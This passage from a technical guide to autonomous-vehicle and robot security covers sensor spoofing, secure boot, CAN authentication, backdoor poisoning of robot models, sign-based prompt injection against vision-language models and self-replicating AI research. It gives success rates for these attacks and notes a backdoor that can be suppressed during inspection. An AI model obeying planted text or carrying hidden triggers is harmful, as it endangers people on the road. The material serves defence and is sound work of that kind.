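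Zhang and colleagues tested single shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres in 300 simulated and 200 recorded real-world cases. They counted a shift as successful if the detected box overlapped the attacker's intended box by more than half. They then applied three consecutive shifts of at most 0.5 metres each in 102 simulated and 45 real-world scenarios. In these scenarios, they counted how often the victim's software predicted that the other vehicle would come within 3 metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking.

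The PoseGuard defence works in three stages. It first selects objects that could affect the vehicle's planned path. It then looks for those whose position differs between the shared data and the vehicle's own sensors. Finally, it compares all participating vehicles' data for a small area around each of these objects. The last stage matters most because a shift in an object's position changes less than 0.04 percent of the shared data and disappears in any average over the whole scene.

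| Attack | Data | Success rate | Detected by PoseGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single shift, full attack | Simulated | 75–94% | 96–99% |
| Single shift, full attack | Real-world | 76% | 81% |
| Single shift, normal signal strength | Simulated | 42–68% | 9–15% |
| Single shift, normal signal strength | Real-world | 58% | 9% |
| Three small shifts | Simulated | 19–50% | 58–84% |
| Three small shifts | Real-world | 7–11% | 49–53% |

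These detection rates are for the last stage alone, with a threshold that raises a false alarm in 5 percent of clean cases. The three other defences in the comparison detected the three small shifts in 4 to 13 percent of cases, little better than chance.

PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification that the full attack uses to make false data outweigh reports from honest vehicles. Without amplification, the attack still succeeded in roughly half of the cases, and PoseGuard missed at least 85 percent of these attacks (middle rows). Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between effectiveness and stealth, but their figures suggest that the attacker loses fairly little effectiveness by omitting the amplification. They did not report whether the attack without amplification also leads to dangerous predictions over several frames.

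The real-world results are also much milder than the simulated ones, since at most 11 percent of scenarios became dangerous. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in a simulator with two cooperating vehicles. The attack caused needless braking in 9 of 12 runs, and the victim lost about half its speed within a second. In 4 of 10 other runs, the attack made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the lane, and the victim braked late. PoseGuard raised an alarm in all 22 runs.

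A vehicle would avoid most of this harm if it used shared data only for places its own sensors cannot see. The dangerous shifts affect nearby vehicles, which are usually visible. An attacker could still place false objects in hidden areas, but these tend to be farther away. In one earlier attack of this kind that Zhang and colleagues examined, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim. They caution that reliably deciding when a vehicle's own view is good enough is still an open problem.

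### What false alarms cost

A false alarm rate of 5 percent would be too high for continuous driving. If just one object per cycle reached PoseGuard's last stage, a vehicle would have 1,800 false alarms an hour. The first two stages reduce the number of objects that reach the last one, but an operator would probably still have to raise the threshold and accept a lower detection rate.

Even a very low false alarm rate can produce many alarms across a fleet. At one false alarm per 100,000 cycles and 36,000 cycles an hour, each vehicle in the example fleet has 0.36 false alarms an hour, and the fleet has 180. Sending them all to the remote staff would more than double their usual 150 requests an hour.

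The operator could require three alarms in a row before the vehicle reacts. If errors in successive cycles are independent, the probability of three false alarms in a row is 10⁻¹⁵, or about once in 15,000 years for the whole fleet. This is far rarer than necessary, so the operator can make the test more sensitive. If it accepts one false alarm in 1,000 cycles, the threshold for g falls from 23 to 13.8, and the smallest deviation that triggers an alarm falls from 2.4 to 1.9 metres. Three false alarms in a row would then occur about once every six days across the fleet.

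Requiring three alarms in a row delays the response. If an attack exceeds the threshold in every cycle, the vehicle reacts 0.2 seconds later, after travelling another 3 metres at full speed. An attack that exceeds it only half the time takes 14 cycles on average to produce three alarms in a row, compared with 2 cycles for a single alarm, so the vehicle travels 21 metres instead of 3. An attacker who knows the rule could also avoid triggering a response by exceeding the threshold twice, pausing for one cycle and starting again. The cumulative sum prevents this because it does not return to zero after one quiet cycle.

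However, errors in successive cycles are rarely independent. A tall building that reflects satellite signals can distort the position for several seconds. Suppose alarms still occur in one cycle out of 100,000, but each has a 50 percent chance of another in the next cycle. The probability of three in a row is then

10⁻⁵ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶

This gives 45 cases an hour across the fleet, rather than one in 15,000 years. Murguia and Ruths' method for setting thresholds also assumes independent random errors, so its results are only a starting point.

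In the drone study, a consistency check called VOGUES raised false alarms in 4 percent of normal cases, but in 66 percent when the person carried an ordinary umbrella. It detected only 52 percent of the umbrella attacks that Xie and colleagues had designed to evade it. Waiting for three alarms would hardly reduce the false alarms, because their cause lasts as long as the umbrella is open.

Errors can also affect many vehicles at once. If workers move a kerb and nobody updates the map, every vehicle that passes may raise an alarm. The example operator therefore uses recorded drives to measure how long false alarms last and where they occur, and sets its thresholds from those results.

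It also makes the response proportionate. After a single alarm, the vehicle ignores the sensor for one cycle and carries on. After three alarms in a row, or one from the cumulative sum, the vehicle slows to 5 metres a second. It contacts the staff only if the disagreement lasts more than 10 seconds. When several vehicles report a problem at the same place within an hour, the staff check the map and look for a nearby transmitter before sending any vehicle to the workshop.

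## Protecting software, models and commands from alteration

Every check on sensor data runs in software. An attacker who alters that software can raise an alarm threshold, hide conflicting readings from two sensors or send the motors commands that the planner never issued. Protection against this begins when the vehicle's computers start up.

### The chain of trust from power-on

Secure boot is a start-up procedure in which each program checks the digital signature of the next before running it. Nothing runs early enough to check the first program, so the manufacturer writes it permanently into the chip, along with a hash of the public key it should trust. In the example vehicle, the chain has four steps:

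1. The fixed program checks and starts the boot loader, a small program that prepares the computer.
2. The boot loader checks and starts the operating system.
3. The operating system checks and starts the perception, planning and control programs.
4. The perception program loads the neural network's weights into memory and compares their hash with a signed list before using them.

A chain that stopped at the third step would miss an altered model, which can change the vehicle's behaviour as much as altered code can. Hashing 2 GB of weights at 1 GB a second takes two seconds, which is acceptable while the vehicle is parked. The program has to hash the copy already loaded into memory, because an attacker could replace a file on disk after it was checked but before it was loaded.

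An old software version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the chip also stores the lowest version number it may start. If a check fails, the computer starts from a second copy, and if that fails too, the vehicle stays parked. Anyone who can corrupt both copies can therefore immobilise the vehicle, but cannot put it on the road with altered software. The electromagnetic pulse described earlier disturbs the check itself, so the computer accepts unverified software without a forged signature.

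### Attestation to the operator

A vehicle needs attestation, which is signed evidence from a device about the software it is running, because secure boot alone does not give a distant operator this information. In the remote attestation architecture set out in RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. For example, a bank's system, as the relying party, might refuse to deal with a computer that is not known to be in a good state.

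In the example fleet, the relying party is the server that gives out delivery orders. Each morning the verifier sends every vehicle a new random number. A security chip in the vehicle signs this number together with a summary, R, of everything loaded since power-on. The random number stops anyone from replaying yesterday's answer. The chip updates the summary before each program starts:

R_new = H(R_old, H(program))

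H is a hash function. A malicious program can add entries after it starts, but it cannot remove the entry that the chip made for it before it started.

The verifier also needs the expected hash of every approved program. If each of 20 computers may run any of three approved versions, a vehicle has about 3.5 billion valid combinations, too many to list. The vehicle therefore sends the individual hashes, and the verifier recomputes R to confirm that the list is complete. If a hash is unknown, the server withholds the day's orders and the vehicle stays at the depot. The cause may be harmless, such as a replacement part that the workshop forgot to register.

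Both procedures show which software the vehicle loaded, but not whether that software has flaws. If the perception program mishandles a malformed message, the vehicle will still load the flawed program and attest to it accurately. An attacker who exploits the flaw while the vehicle is running changes the program in memory after the chip has recorded its hash, so the next report still lists the original program. A restart removes the change unless stored data brings it back, so the example vehicles restart every night.

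### Components from several suppliers

A vehicle's hardware, software and cloud services often come from different companies. Hamad and colleagues point out that each company may want to check a program's authenticity itself. They also want hardware and software to authenticate each other when a workshop replaces a part or a program moves to another computer, because approved software can still be wrong for a particular component. They suggest an identity system in which each company publishes its own keys in a public store that nobody can alter, so no single authority has to vouch for every company.

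Each additional signing key is one more that someone can steal. The example vehicle limits each supplier's key to that supplier's component, so a thief with the lidar maker's key cannot sign braking software.

Sayar and colleagues distinguish four supply-chain stages. Signatures give the best protection in distribution and deployment, when a finished component travels to the vehicle. They give little protection in manufacture, because an attacker who changes a program on the supplier's build server before the supplier signs it obtains a valid signature for the altered version. The example operator requires suppliers of driving software to compile the same source code on two separately managed servers and compare the hashes of the compiled programs. This exposes a compromised server, but not malicious code in the source.

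### Authentic and fresh commands

Even when the right programs are running, they must exchange commands safely. The CAN bus, a network that links control computers in many vehicles, has no built-in authentication. According to Hamad and colleagues, an attacker on the network can impersonate a safety-critical controller just by using its identifier. A message authentication code prevents this unless the attacker has the key.

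Which computers hold the key depends on the design. A command may have to cross two networks joined by an intermediate controller. If each network protects its own link, the controller must store keys, and an attacker who takes it over can forge commands. End-to-end protection avoids this, but prevents the controller from freely rewriting the message's addressing information. The example vehicle uses end-to-end protection for steering and braking, with a separate key for each pair of computers. A single key for the whole vehicle would be simpler, but would let the entertainment system forge a braking command.

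To stop replayed commands, the tag also covers a counter that goes up with every message. If a controller sends 100 messages a second for 10 hours a day, a 32-bit counter runs out after a little over three years, so a vehicle with a 15-year life needs a longer counter or regular key changes. The counter must also survive a loss of power, because restarting it at zero would make old recorded commands valid again.

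Counters do not detect delay. If an attacker holds back a stream of commands for two seconds and then releases it in order, every counter value is still correct. A timestamp reveals the delay if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree.

The example vehicle checks that approvals from remote staff are recent using only its own clock. It attaches a random number to each video image and records when it sent the image. Each approval must contain the number of the last image the staff member saw and identify the junction it applies to. The vehicle rejects the approval if that image is more than a second old. On a slow link, the vehicle may have to ask repeatedly, in which case it takes another route.

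### How long a 24-bit tag lasts

A classic CAN message holds only 8 bytes of data, so designers often shorten the tag to 24 bits. An attacker without the key can still guess. Each random guess has a chance of 1 in 2²⁴, or 1 in 16,777,216, and only the receiver can tell whether it is right. At 1,000 guesses a second, the average wait for the first success is

16,777,216 / 1,000 ≈ 16,777 seconds, or about 4.7 hours

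The attacker has an even chance after 3.2 hours and an 88 percent chance within one 10-hour working day.

One successful guess may have little effect on steering, because the next genuine command arrives within 100 milliseconds and the controller limits how far each command can turn the wheels. A successful guess matters more for a command that takes effect once, such as unlocking the cargo door. The example vehicle protects such commands with a 64-bit tag, which would take an average of 585 million years to guess at the same rate. Newer versions of CAN and automotive Ethernet have room for longer tags in every message.

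Where the tag has to stay short, the receiver needs a rate limit and an alarm. The example controllers check at most 100 messages a second from any one sender, which lengthens an attacker's average wait for a successful guess from 4.7 to 47 hours. CAN already discards messages damaged by electrical noise, so invalid tags are rare in normal operation. Ten within a second raise an alarm, and the vehicle then stops within a minute. The attacker can make 6,000 guesses in that minute, with about a 1 in 2,800 chance that one succeeds.

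Both measures help an attacker who only wants to stop the vehicle. Forged messages use up the permitted checks, so the controller also discards some genuine commands. The steering and braking controllers therefore each store a short planned path to a standstill, which they can follow without further messages.

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Learned models need separate treatment because their behaviour comes from training data, and an engineer cannot find malicious instructions by reading a network's weights, as they might by reading source code. An attacker can poison a model by adding examples to its training data, often to create a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger is present.

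Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, planted backdoors in four vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They poisoned one percent of the training demonstrations to make the robot ignore its instruction when a trigger, an extra object on the table, was present, and instead pick up that object and put it on a plate. In simulation, the robot did so in 78.2 percent of triggered runs on average. Without the trigger, the models succeeded at their normal tasks only 3.8 percentage points less often than clean models.

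They repeated the attack on a real robot arm, with 2 poisoned and 200 clean demonstrations for each of four tasks. In 80 runs with the trigger, the arm completed the attacker's task 46 times and failed at its proper task 72 times. In 80 runs without the trigger, it succeeded at its proper task 48 times, compared with 50 for a clean model, a difference far too small for an acceptance test to detect.

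The attacker in this study knows the model completely and controls its fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. This fits a dishonest training contractor better than an outsider who slips files into a data set. Success on one benchmark fell from 86.4 to 68.8 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 20.4 percent with an ordinary object as the trigger.

An attacker with less control is still dangerous. Huang and colleagues also tested an earlier attack, GoBA, which uses a fixed trigger and ordinary training. With the same 1 percent of poisoned data, GoBA made the robot complete the attacker's task in only 13 percent of runs but fail at its own task in about 80 percent. For a vehicle in traffic, such a failure could be enough to cause a collision. GoBA also reduced normal performance by 8.7 points, a drop that a careful tester could notice.

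Cleaning the model afterwards worked poorly. The main attack still succeeded in 73.4 percent of benchmark runs after 5,000 further training steps on clean data, and in 72.6 percent when the camera images were blurred.

*State Backdoor* (2026) places the trigger in the robot's own state instead of a visible object, so an image filter cannot remove it. *AttackVLA* (2025) combines a visual trigger with a textual one, so a tester may have to guess both. The attacks in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) include a signal that suppresses the backdoor, which could help an attacker hide it during an inspection. Poisoning rates in these experiments were often much higher than 1 percent, at 10 percent in *State Backdoor* and usually 20 percent in the suppression study.

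### What signing, provenance and testing can detect

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from and who has handled it. In the example fleet, every vehicle signs the clips it uploads, and every person who labels a clip signs the label.

| Alteration | Signature on the model file | Provenance records | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody changes the weights after signing | Detects it | No help | Detects it only if a test shows changed behaviour |
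| An outsider adds training examples | No help | Detect the missing signatures | Detects it only if a test includes the trigger |
| An authorised contributor supplies poisoned examples | No help | Identify the source once somebody is suspicious | Same |
| A contractor adds a backdoor during training | No help | No help if the contractor hides the change | Same |

Testing often misses the trigger because ordinary test scenes rarely include it. If a trigger occurs in one in 100,000 scenes, a test with 10,000 random scenes has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. Adding unusual objects to the test scenes makes finding the trigger more likely, but testers cannot try every possible object.

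Provenance helps the operator limit how much any one source can contribute. Suppose the operator trains on 100,000 clips, 200 from each vehicle. To poison one percent of them, or 1,000 clips, an attacker would need the uploads of five vehicles. A labelling contractor who handles a tenth of the clips could poison 10,000. The example operator therefore splits the labelling among several contractors and has a second person relabel a random sample. It also does the final training on its own computers, which removes the strongest attacker in Huang and colleagues' study but costs more than buying a finished model.

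These measures do not rule out a backdoor in a supplier's base model. The vehicle's backup detector reduces the harm such a backdoor could do, because the detector contains no learned model.

### Text that acts as an instruction

A model that takes instructions in language can also fail when nobody has altered its weights. Some robots and experimental vehicles choose their next action with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and responds in text. The model receives both the operator's instructions and the words on nearby signs as input, and it may follow a sign instead of the operator, which is called prompt injection.

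*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes two routes of attack. An attacker can change the task instruction before it reaches the robot, for example in a compromised task queue, or place text in the robot's surroundings, such as a label on an appliance. Message authentication protects against an outsider changing the instruction, but not against text placed in the surroundings.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested printed signs against a small robotic vehicle. Another vehicle stood directly ahead, so the correct command was to stop. The attacker could not touch the vehicle or see inside the model, but knew the model's task and standing instructions and could query it beforehand. The team used those queries to choose the wording and colours of each sign, then photographed the scene from the vehicle under varied lighting and recorded the model's commands.

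| Model | Wrongly told to proceed, no sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17% | 54% | 42% |

GPT-4o recognised the obstacle and wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but it told the vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe. In a separate simulation, a drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When the researchers put a "Safe to land" sign on the debris-covered roof, the drone landed there in 92 percent of runs.

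The signs' appearance mattered as well as their wording. On a set of landing images, plain signs misled GPT-4o in 25.5 percent of cases, and signs with optimised colours misled it in 72.8 percent. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, and these would be less conspicuous to many passers-by.

Both models date from 2024 and had no special training for driving, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The vehicle also had no independent check on the model's commands, which a commercial vehicle should have.

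Telling the model to ignore all text would create another danger. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a test in which an unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement, but also drove on past a "Road Closed" sign. The paper's defence checks whether text is relevant to the task and compares it with the rest of the scene. It dismissed the advertisement, and in a drone-landing case it rejected a misleading sign because people were visible on the roof. These are individual cases, and the defence still relies on a model that an attacker can try to deceive.

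### Limiting what a misled model can do

Defences are more dependable when their designers assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong source. A software agent that pays the example operator's invoices, for instance, might receive one containing a hidden instruction to send the money elsewhere.

The operator first separates data from instructions. The model that reads the invoice can only fill in the payee, the amount and the date. It cannot call other programs, so an instruction in the document can at worst put wrong values in these fields. An ordinary program then makes the payment. It pays only suppliers on an approved list, at most ten times a day and up to 500 euros each time. Even if the model is completely misled, wrong payments can total at most 5,000 euros a day, all to known suppliers. Staff must approve every larger bill and every new supplier.

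A vehicle can apply the same principle to driving. If the example fleet used a vision-language model for unusual scenes, the model could choose only from a short list: continue, slow down, stop, take another route or ask the staff. A separate program would check each choice against fixed rules. It would reject "continue" whenever the backup detector marked an occupied cell within the braking distance, regardless of the sign's text or the model's explanation. A rule of this kind would have blocked the command to proceed in Burbano and colleagues' test if the sensors had detected the vehicle ahead.

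The checking program must not rely on the model's description of the scene. GPT-4o described the danger correctly but still gave the wrong command, so asking the same model to review its plan would be a weak safeguard.

Fixed rules also do not prevent every attack. A false "Road Closed" sign makes a vehicle stop or take a detour, and the rules permit both. An attacker could use such signs to delay deliveries or send many vehicles down one street. The example operator treats several such detours at one place as a possible attack and has a staff member look at the images.

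### AI worms

A worm is malicious software that copies itself between computers without human help. In October 2026, a cybersecurity expert warned in Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior* that AI worms could threaten cars and drones. Anthropic had published research on self-replicating AI eleven days earlier, but it involved much simpler devices.

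In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that small models may be months away from copying themselves across connected devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. In *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices*, Landymore (2026) adds that a small model ran across 15 TV boxes with 4 GB of memory each. These findings concern cheap household devices and are not evidence that a worm can break into a vehicle.

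## Limiting what the system reveals

A vehicle can disclose a great deal even when it runs exactly the software its operator approved. The table lists what an outsider could learn from a vehicle and why it matters.

| Information | Possible misuse |
|---|---|
| People and places on camera | A stalker finds a person, or a burglar studies a building's entrances |
| Location and routes | A thief waits where a loaded vehicle will pass |
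| Perception model | A competitor copies it, or an attacker uses it to design attacks |
| Maps | An intruder learns the layout of a depot or another closed site |
| Mission, including orders and customers | A burglar learns when a household is away |
| Weaknesses, such as fault codes and difficult junctions | An attacker chooses the best place to stop vehicles |

Hamad and colleagues add user settings and service credentials, with which a vehicle logs in to outside services.

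Someone can steal this information from a parked vehicle or a server. A manufacturer or operator can also collect more than it needs, so one mistake exposes years of data. An observer without access to the data may still infer it from the timing of encrypted messages or from the updates that vehicles send to improve a shared model.

### Volkswagen's position data

In 2024 Volkswagen's software subsidiary Cariad left data from 807,357 electric cars accessible in Amazon's cloud. This happened because a server on the internet gave out a copy of its working memory, which contained access credentials for other systems, according to *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht*, the slides of Flüpke and Kreil's talk to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

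Those systems held 9.5 TB of status messages about batteries, charging, ignition and warning lights. The messages included 893 million positions, or about 1,100 per car. Other records contained the names and email addresses of more than 600,000 customers, some with home addresses and dates of birth, and a user ID linked customers to cars. The data showed where people lived and worked, when they took their children to school and who visited a brothel. They also revealed police operations in Hamburg and cars belonging to intelligence staff.

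Cariad called the exposure a "misconfiguration". Mulach reports in *Data from 800000 Volkswagen EVs exposed after security lapse* that the company said it pseudonymised the data, never combined them in a way that could identify individuals, and knew of no access by anyone but the club. Pseudonyms give little protection here, because a car that spends every night outside the same house points to the people who live there.

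The positions of 468,721 cars were accurate to about 10 centimetres, while those of the other 338,636 were rounded to about 10 kilometres. The German technology site heise online attributes the precise positions to Volkswagen and Seat cars, and the slides' figures for each model fit that split. However, a DPA agency report, Carsifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024), also lists Audi and Škoda. Flüpke and Kreil say that Volkswagen forgot to shorten the precise coordinates. Dropping five decimal places would have hidden people's homes and still let engineers compare batteries in warm and cold regions.

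### Telemetry from a humanoid robot

Unlike the data Volkswagen stored, the data sent by the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, is disputed. For *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) recorded the robot's outgoing messages for ten minutes in September 2025. Every 300 seconds, without notifying its user, the robot sent a report of about 4.5 KB on its battery, its orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and the state of its software.

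Their paper calls the robot a covert surveillance node. The abstract of a longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits. The recorded messages do not establish that it transmits such data, and the shorter paper acknowledges that the inspection was too limited to confirm it. *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (IEEE Robotics and Automation Society) reports that Mayoral-Vilches found data streams that could include audio and images.

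The paper gives a data rate of about 1 megabit a second to one of the servers, which is more than 8,000 times what the status reports need and remains unexplained. That would be enough for compressed video, but the content cannot be identified from the data rate alone.

Unitree replied that its robots work offline by default. It said that once a user connects them, they send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or local regions (Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics addresses robot security flaw update imminent*). In 2026, Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* reported that no independent audit of the whole platform had settled the matter. The evidence supports the claim that the robots send undisclosed status reports, but not that they film in secret. Ten minutes of recorded traffic would include only two or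 three reports, so a buyer with sensitive premises should record the robot's traffic for weeks and block any connection it does not need.

### Deciding what leaves the vehicle

If the example operator uploads 0.1 percent of its raw sensor data to train new models, each vehicle sends 36 seconds of recording a day, or 36 GB, and the fleet sends 18 TB. Spread over the 10-hour day, the uploads average 8 megabits a second per vehicle and 4 gigabits a second for the fleet.

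However, limiting the volume of data does little for privacy. Recording one position every 10 seconds, at 20 bytes each, produces 72 KB a day. That is two millionths of the upload, but it reveals the vehicle's whole route.

The operator therefore makes six choices in a fixed order.

| Choice | In the example fleet | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Do not collect | No microphones; clips only when the main and backup detectors disagree | Engineers miss errors that both detectors make |
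| Process on board | The vehicle reports "lane blocked" instead of sending video | Nobody can check the report later |
| Delete after use | Clips expire after 90 days unless engineers select them for training | Copies survive in backups |
| Blur or aggregate | The vehicle blurs faces and number plates; the server rounds old positions to about 1 km | Clothing, place and time identify somebody |
| Encrypt in storage and in transit | Each vehicle has its own key | An intruder uses a valid login |
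| Restrict access | Names and positions sit on separate systems | An employee misuses permitted access |

The order matters because discarded data cannot leak, while encryption and access rules depend on keys and people. In the Volkswagen case, the people who found the exposure obtained working credentials, and disk encryption alone would not have stopped anyone who logged in with those credentials. Recordings kept for investigators need separate rules, since deleting them early would destroy evidence.

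Choosing clips by disagreement reduces the fleet's daily upload from 18 TB to 250 GB if each vehicle sends five two-second clips a day from one camera that produces 50 MB a second. With the 90-day limit, a server holds at most 22.5 TB of unselected clips.

Blurring is less reliable. If each of the 2,500 daily clips shows four people and the software misses 1 percent of faces, 100 recognisable faces reach the server every day. Blurring also removes information that a model may need, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at the vehicle. An operator that needs unblurred faces should keep those clips in a separate store and delete them sooner.

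Customers can agree to let a manufacturer use recordings from their cars, but passers-by who appear in them have no say. *Datenschutzbehörden im Austausch mit der Volkswagen AG über neuartige Datenverarbeitung in Kundenfahrzeugen* (2024), from Bavaria's data protection authority (BayLDA), describes Volkswagen's plan to use camera and sensor sequences from customers' cars to develop driving functions.

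Software agents can disclose data through ordinary actions. For example, a hidden instruction in a document might make an agent include a customer's address in a web search. The operator's invoice agent already has limits that prevent such a search, and it can read only the invoice it is processing.

### Computing on encrypted data

Encryption protects data on the way to a server, but the server normally has to decrypt the data before using them in calculations. Running a conventional guidance system on another company's server therefore reveals the vehicle's path, as Solnør, Petrovic and Fossen (2020) point out in *Towards Oblivious Guidance Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*.

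Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. With the additive form, the server can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones, which are the only operations many control rules need. *Dynamic controller that operates over homomorphically encrypted data for infinite time horizon* (2019) applies this form to controllers.

Suppose a cloud service controls battery cooling at the depot. The cooling level is 2a + b, where a is the battery's temperature above its target and b is the charging rate. With a = 3 and b = 4, the level should be 10. The following example uses the Paillier scheme, a common additive method, with unrealistically small numbers.

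The vehicle picks two secret primes, 3 and 5, and publishes their product, 15. It encrypts a number m by choosing a random number r and calculating

c = (1 + 15m) × r¹⁵ mod 225

where "mod 225" means the remainder after division by 225, the square of 15.

1. With r = 2, the vehicle encrypts 3 as 53. With r = 7, it encrypts 4 as 223.
2. The cloud calculates 53 × 53 × 223 mod 225, which is 7. Multiplying encrypted numbers adds the originals, and using 53 twice doubles a.
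3. The vehicle calculates 7⁴ mod 225 = 151, then (151 − 1)/15 = 10, and finally 10 × 4 mod 15 = 10. The power and the multiplier, both 4 here, come from the secret primes.

The cloud has processed 53, 223 and 7 without having access to 3, 4 or 10. It does have access to the weights in the control rule and the arrival time of each message.

The number 15 is easy to factor, so real keys are much longer. With a typical 2,048-bit key, each encrypted number takes up 512 bytes. If the vehicle encrypted the 100 MB from one perception cycle as separate 4-byte numbers, the result would be 12.8 GB.

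*On Securing Cloud-Hosted Cyber-Physical Systems Using Trusted Execution Environments* (Naseri, Lucia and colleagues, 2021) lists this growth and possible exposure of the control logic among the drawbacks. It also warns that outsiders can alter encrypted values without reading them. In the example, anyone who multiplies the cloud's answer by 16 gets 112, which decrypts to 11 instead of 10. The vehicle must therefore authenticate the cloud's messages and apply its own limits to every answer.

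### Why encrypted control suits slow tasks

There are few published timing results. *Encrypted Cloud-Based Set-Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (Naseri, Lucia and Youssef, 2022) combined additive encryption with model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead, and tested the combination on two simulated water tanks. Ali, Manzoor and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud Control Systems*, an earlier version of their 2026 review, that the computation at the actuator took at most 12 milliseconds per step.

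*Secure MPC-Based Path Following for UAS in Adverse Network Environment* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) used Paillier encryption to guide a simulated drone along a path. The 2025 review reports that computing time in this system grew rapidly with key length, so stronger protection slowed control. The 2026 version drops the numerical comparison because the two studies used different machines, settings and measures.

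Twelve milliseconds would fit into the example vehicle's 100-millisecond cycle, but it covers only the actuator's share of the work. The 2025 review gives a delay of 50 to 500 milliseconds for cloud control, so the network and server could use up the whole cycle. A battery's temperature changes over minutes, so a half-second delay makes no difference to it. The example operator could reasonably use encrypted control for depot cooling and charging schedules, but not for steering or braking.

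Fully homomorphic encryption also lets the server multiply encrypted numbers by each other, which more complex rules require. *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (Yuca, 2025) notes that privacy-preserving methods, many of which encrypt individual bits, require a lot of computation. *Bootstrapping Guarantees* (2024) describes a problem specific to control, in which a controller that feeds each result into the next calculation eventually exceeds the number of operations the encryption was set up for.

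More recently, *Safety and Security* (2026) experimentally validates predictive control in which the cloud evaluates the whole control law on encrypted values. The law is a polynomial, which needs only additions and multiplications. Perception networks are far larger and would be much harder to run this way within a deadline.

Encryption also leaves the timing of messages visible. Feng and Nekouei (2023) designed encrypted cloud control for a building's heating and ventilation system, whose sensor readings can reveal whether anyone is home. To save computation, their controller communicates only when certain events occur. The timing of those events can also reveal occupancy, so they had to protect the timing too.

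The example fleet has the same problem with its help requests. Each vehicle sends about three a day, each with 30 seconds of video at 4 megabits a second, for a total of 45 MB a day. To hide when the requests occur, a vehicle would have to transmit at that rate all day, which would take 18 GB, or 400 times as much data. The operator instead fixes the size and timing of routine status messages, and accepts that a nearby observer can notice a help request.

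### Shared model updates and differential privacy

Federated learning lets vehicles improve a shared model without uploading images. Each vehicle trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights, but these changes can still reveal the data. In the simplest model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results, one training step on one image changes each weight in proportion to its pixel, so the update is a scaled copy of the image.

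Averaging over many images blurs this copy, and additive encryption lets a server sum the updates without reading any of them. *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning in Internet of Vehicle Applications* (2025) describes a system that encrypts only selected model parameters to save computation and bandwidth. Somebody must still decrypt the total, which may reveal something about one unusual contribution.

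Differential privacy limits what any published result can reveal about one person, by adding random noise. A method M has this property if

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set of possible results S and any two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

Suppose the operator tells the city how many households in each street received a delivery that day. One household changes the count by at most one. With ε = 0.5, its presence can change the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most 1.65. The standard method, adding Laplace noise, causes an average error of 1/ε, or two households. That error hardly matters for a count of 400, but it makes a count of three nearly useless.

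Repeated publication weakens the guarantee. After 30 daily figures, the values of ε add up to 15, and the factor rises from 1.65 to about 3.3 million. To keep the monthly total at 0.5, the operator would have to accept an average error of 60 households in each daily figure. If the city needs only the number of households served at least once that month, the operator can instead publish a single figure with an average error of about two households.

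For model training, the engineers cap the size of each vehicle's update and add noise to the total. This also limits how far one compromised vehicle can influence the model, but the model learns less from rare scenes. If only one vehicle in the fleet has recorded a child on a horse, the noise may hide that example. Differential privacy therefore suits traffic statistics and common objects better than the rare cases on which safety often depends.

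### Copying the perception model

Several attacks described earlier, including SlowLiDAR and SlowTrack, require complete knowledge of the victim's detector. An attacker can get this knowledge by reading the weights from a stolen computer, or through model extraction, which involves showing the system many images and training a substitute on its outputs.

A limit on queries works for a cloud service but not for hardware the attacker owns. An attacker who buys a perception computer from a second-hand parts dealer can use it to label 10 images a second, or 864,000 a day. Encrypting the weights with a key that never leaves the security chip prevents direct copying but not extraction through queries. Withholding the detector's confidence scores would make its answers less useful to the attacker, but the tracker and planner need those scores.

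The example operator encrypts the weights and removes diagnostic outputs that the vehicle does not use. It also assumes in its threat analysis that a determined attacker has a good copy of the model. Because secrecy only makes an attack harder, the vehicle's safety must rest on the backup detector and the vehicle's own limits.

### The US connected-vehicle rule

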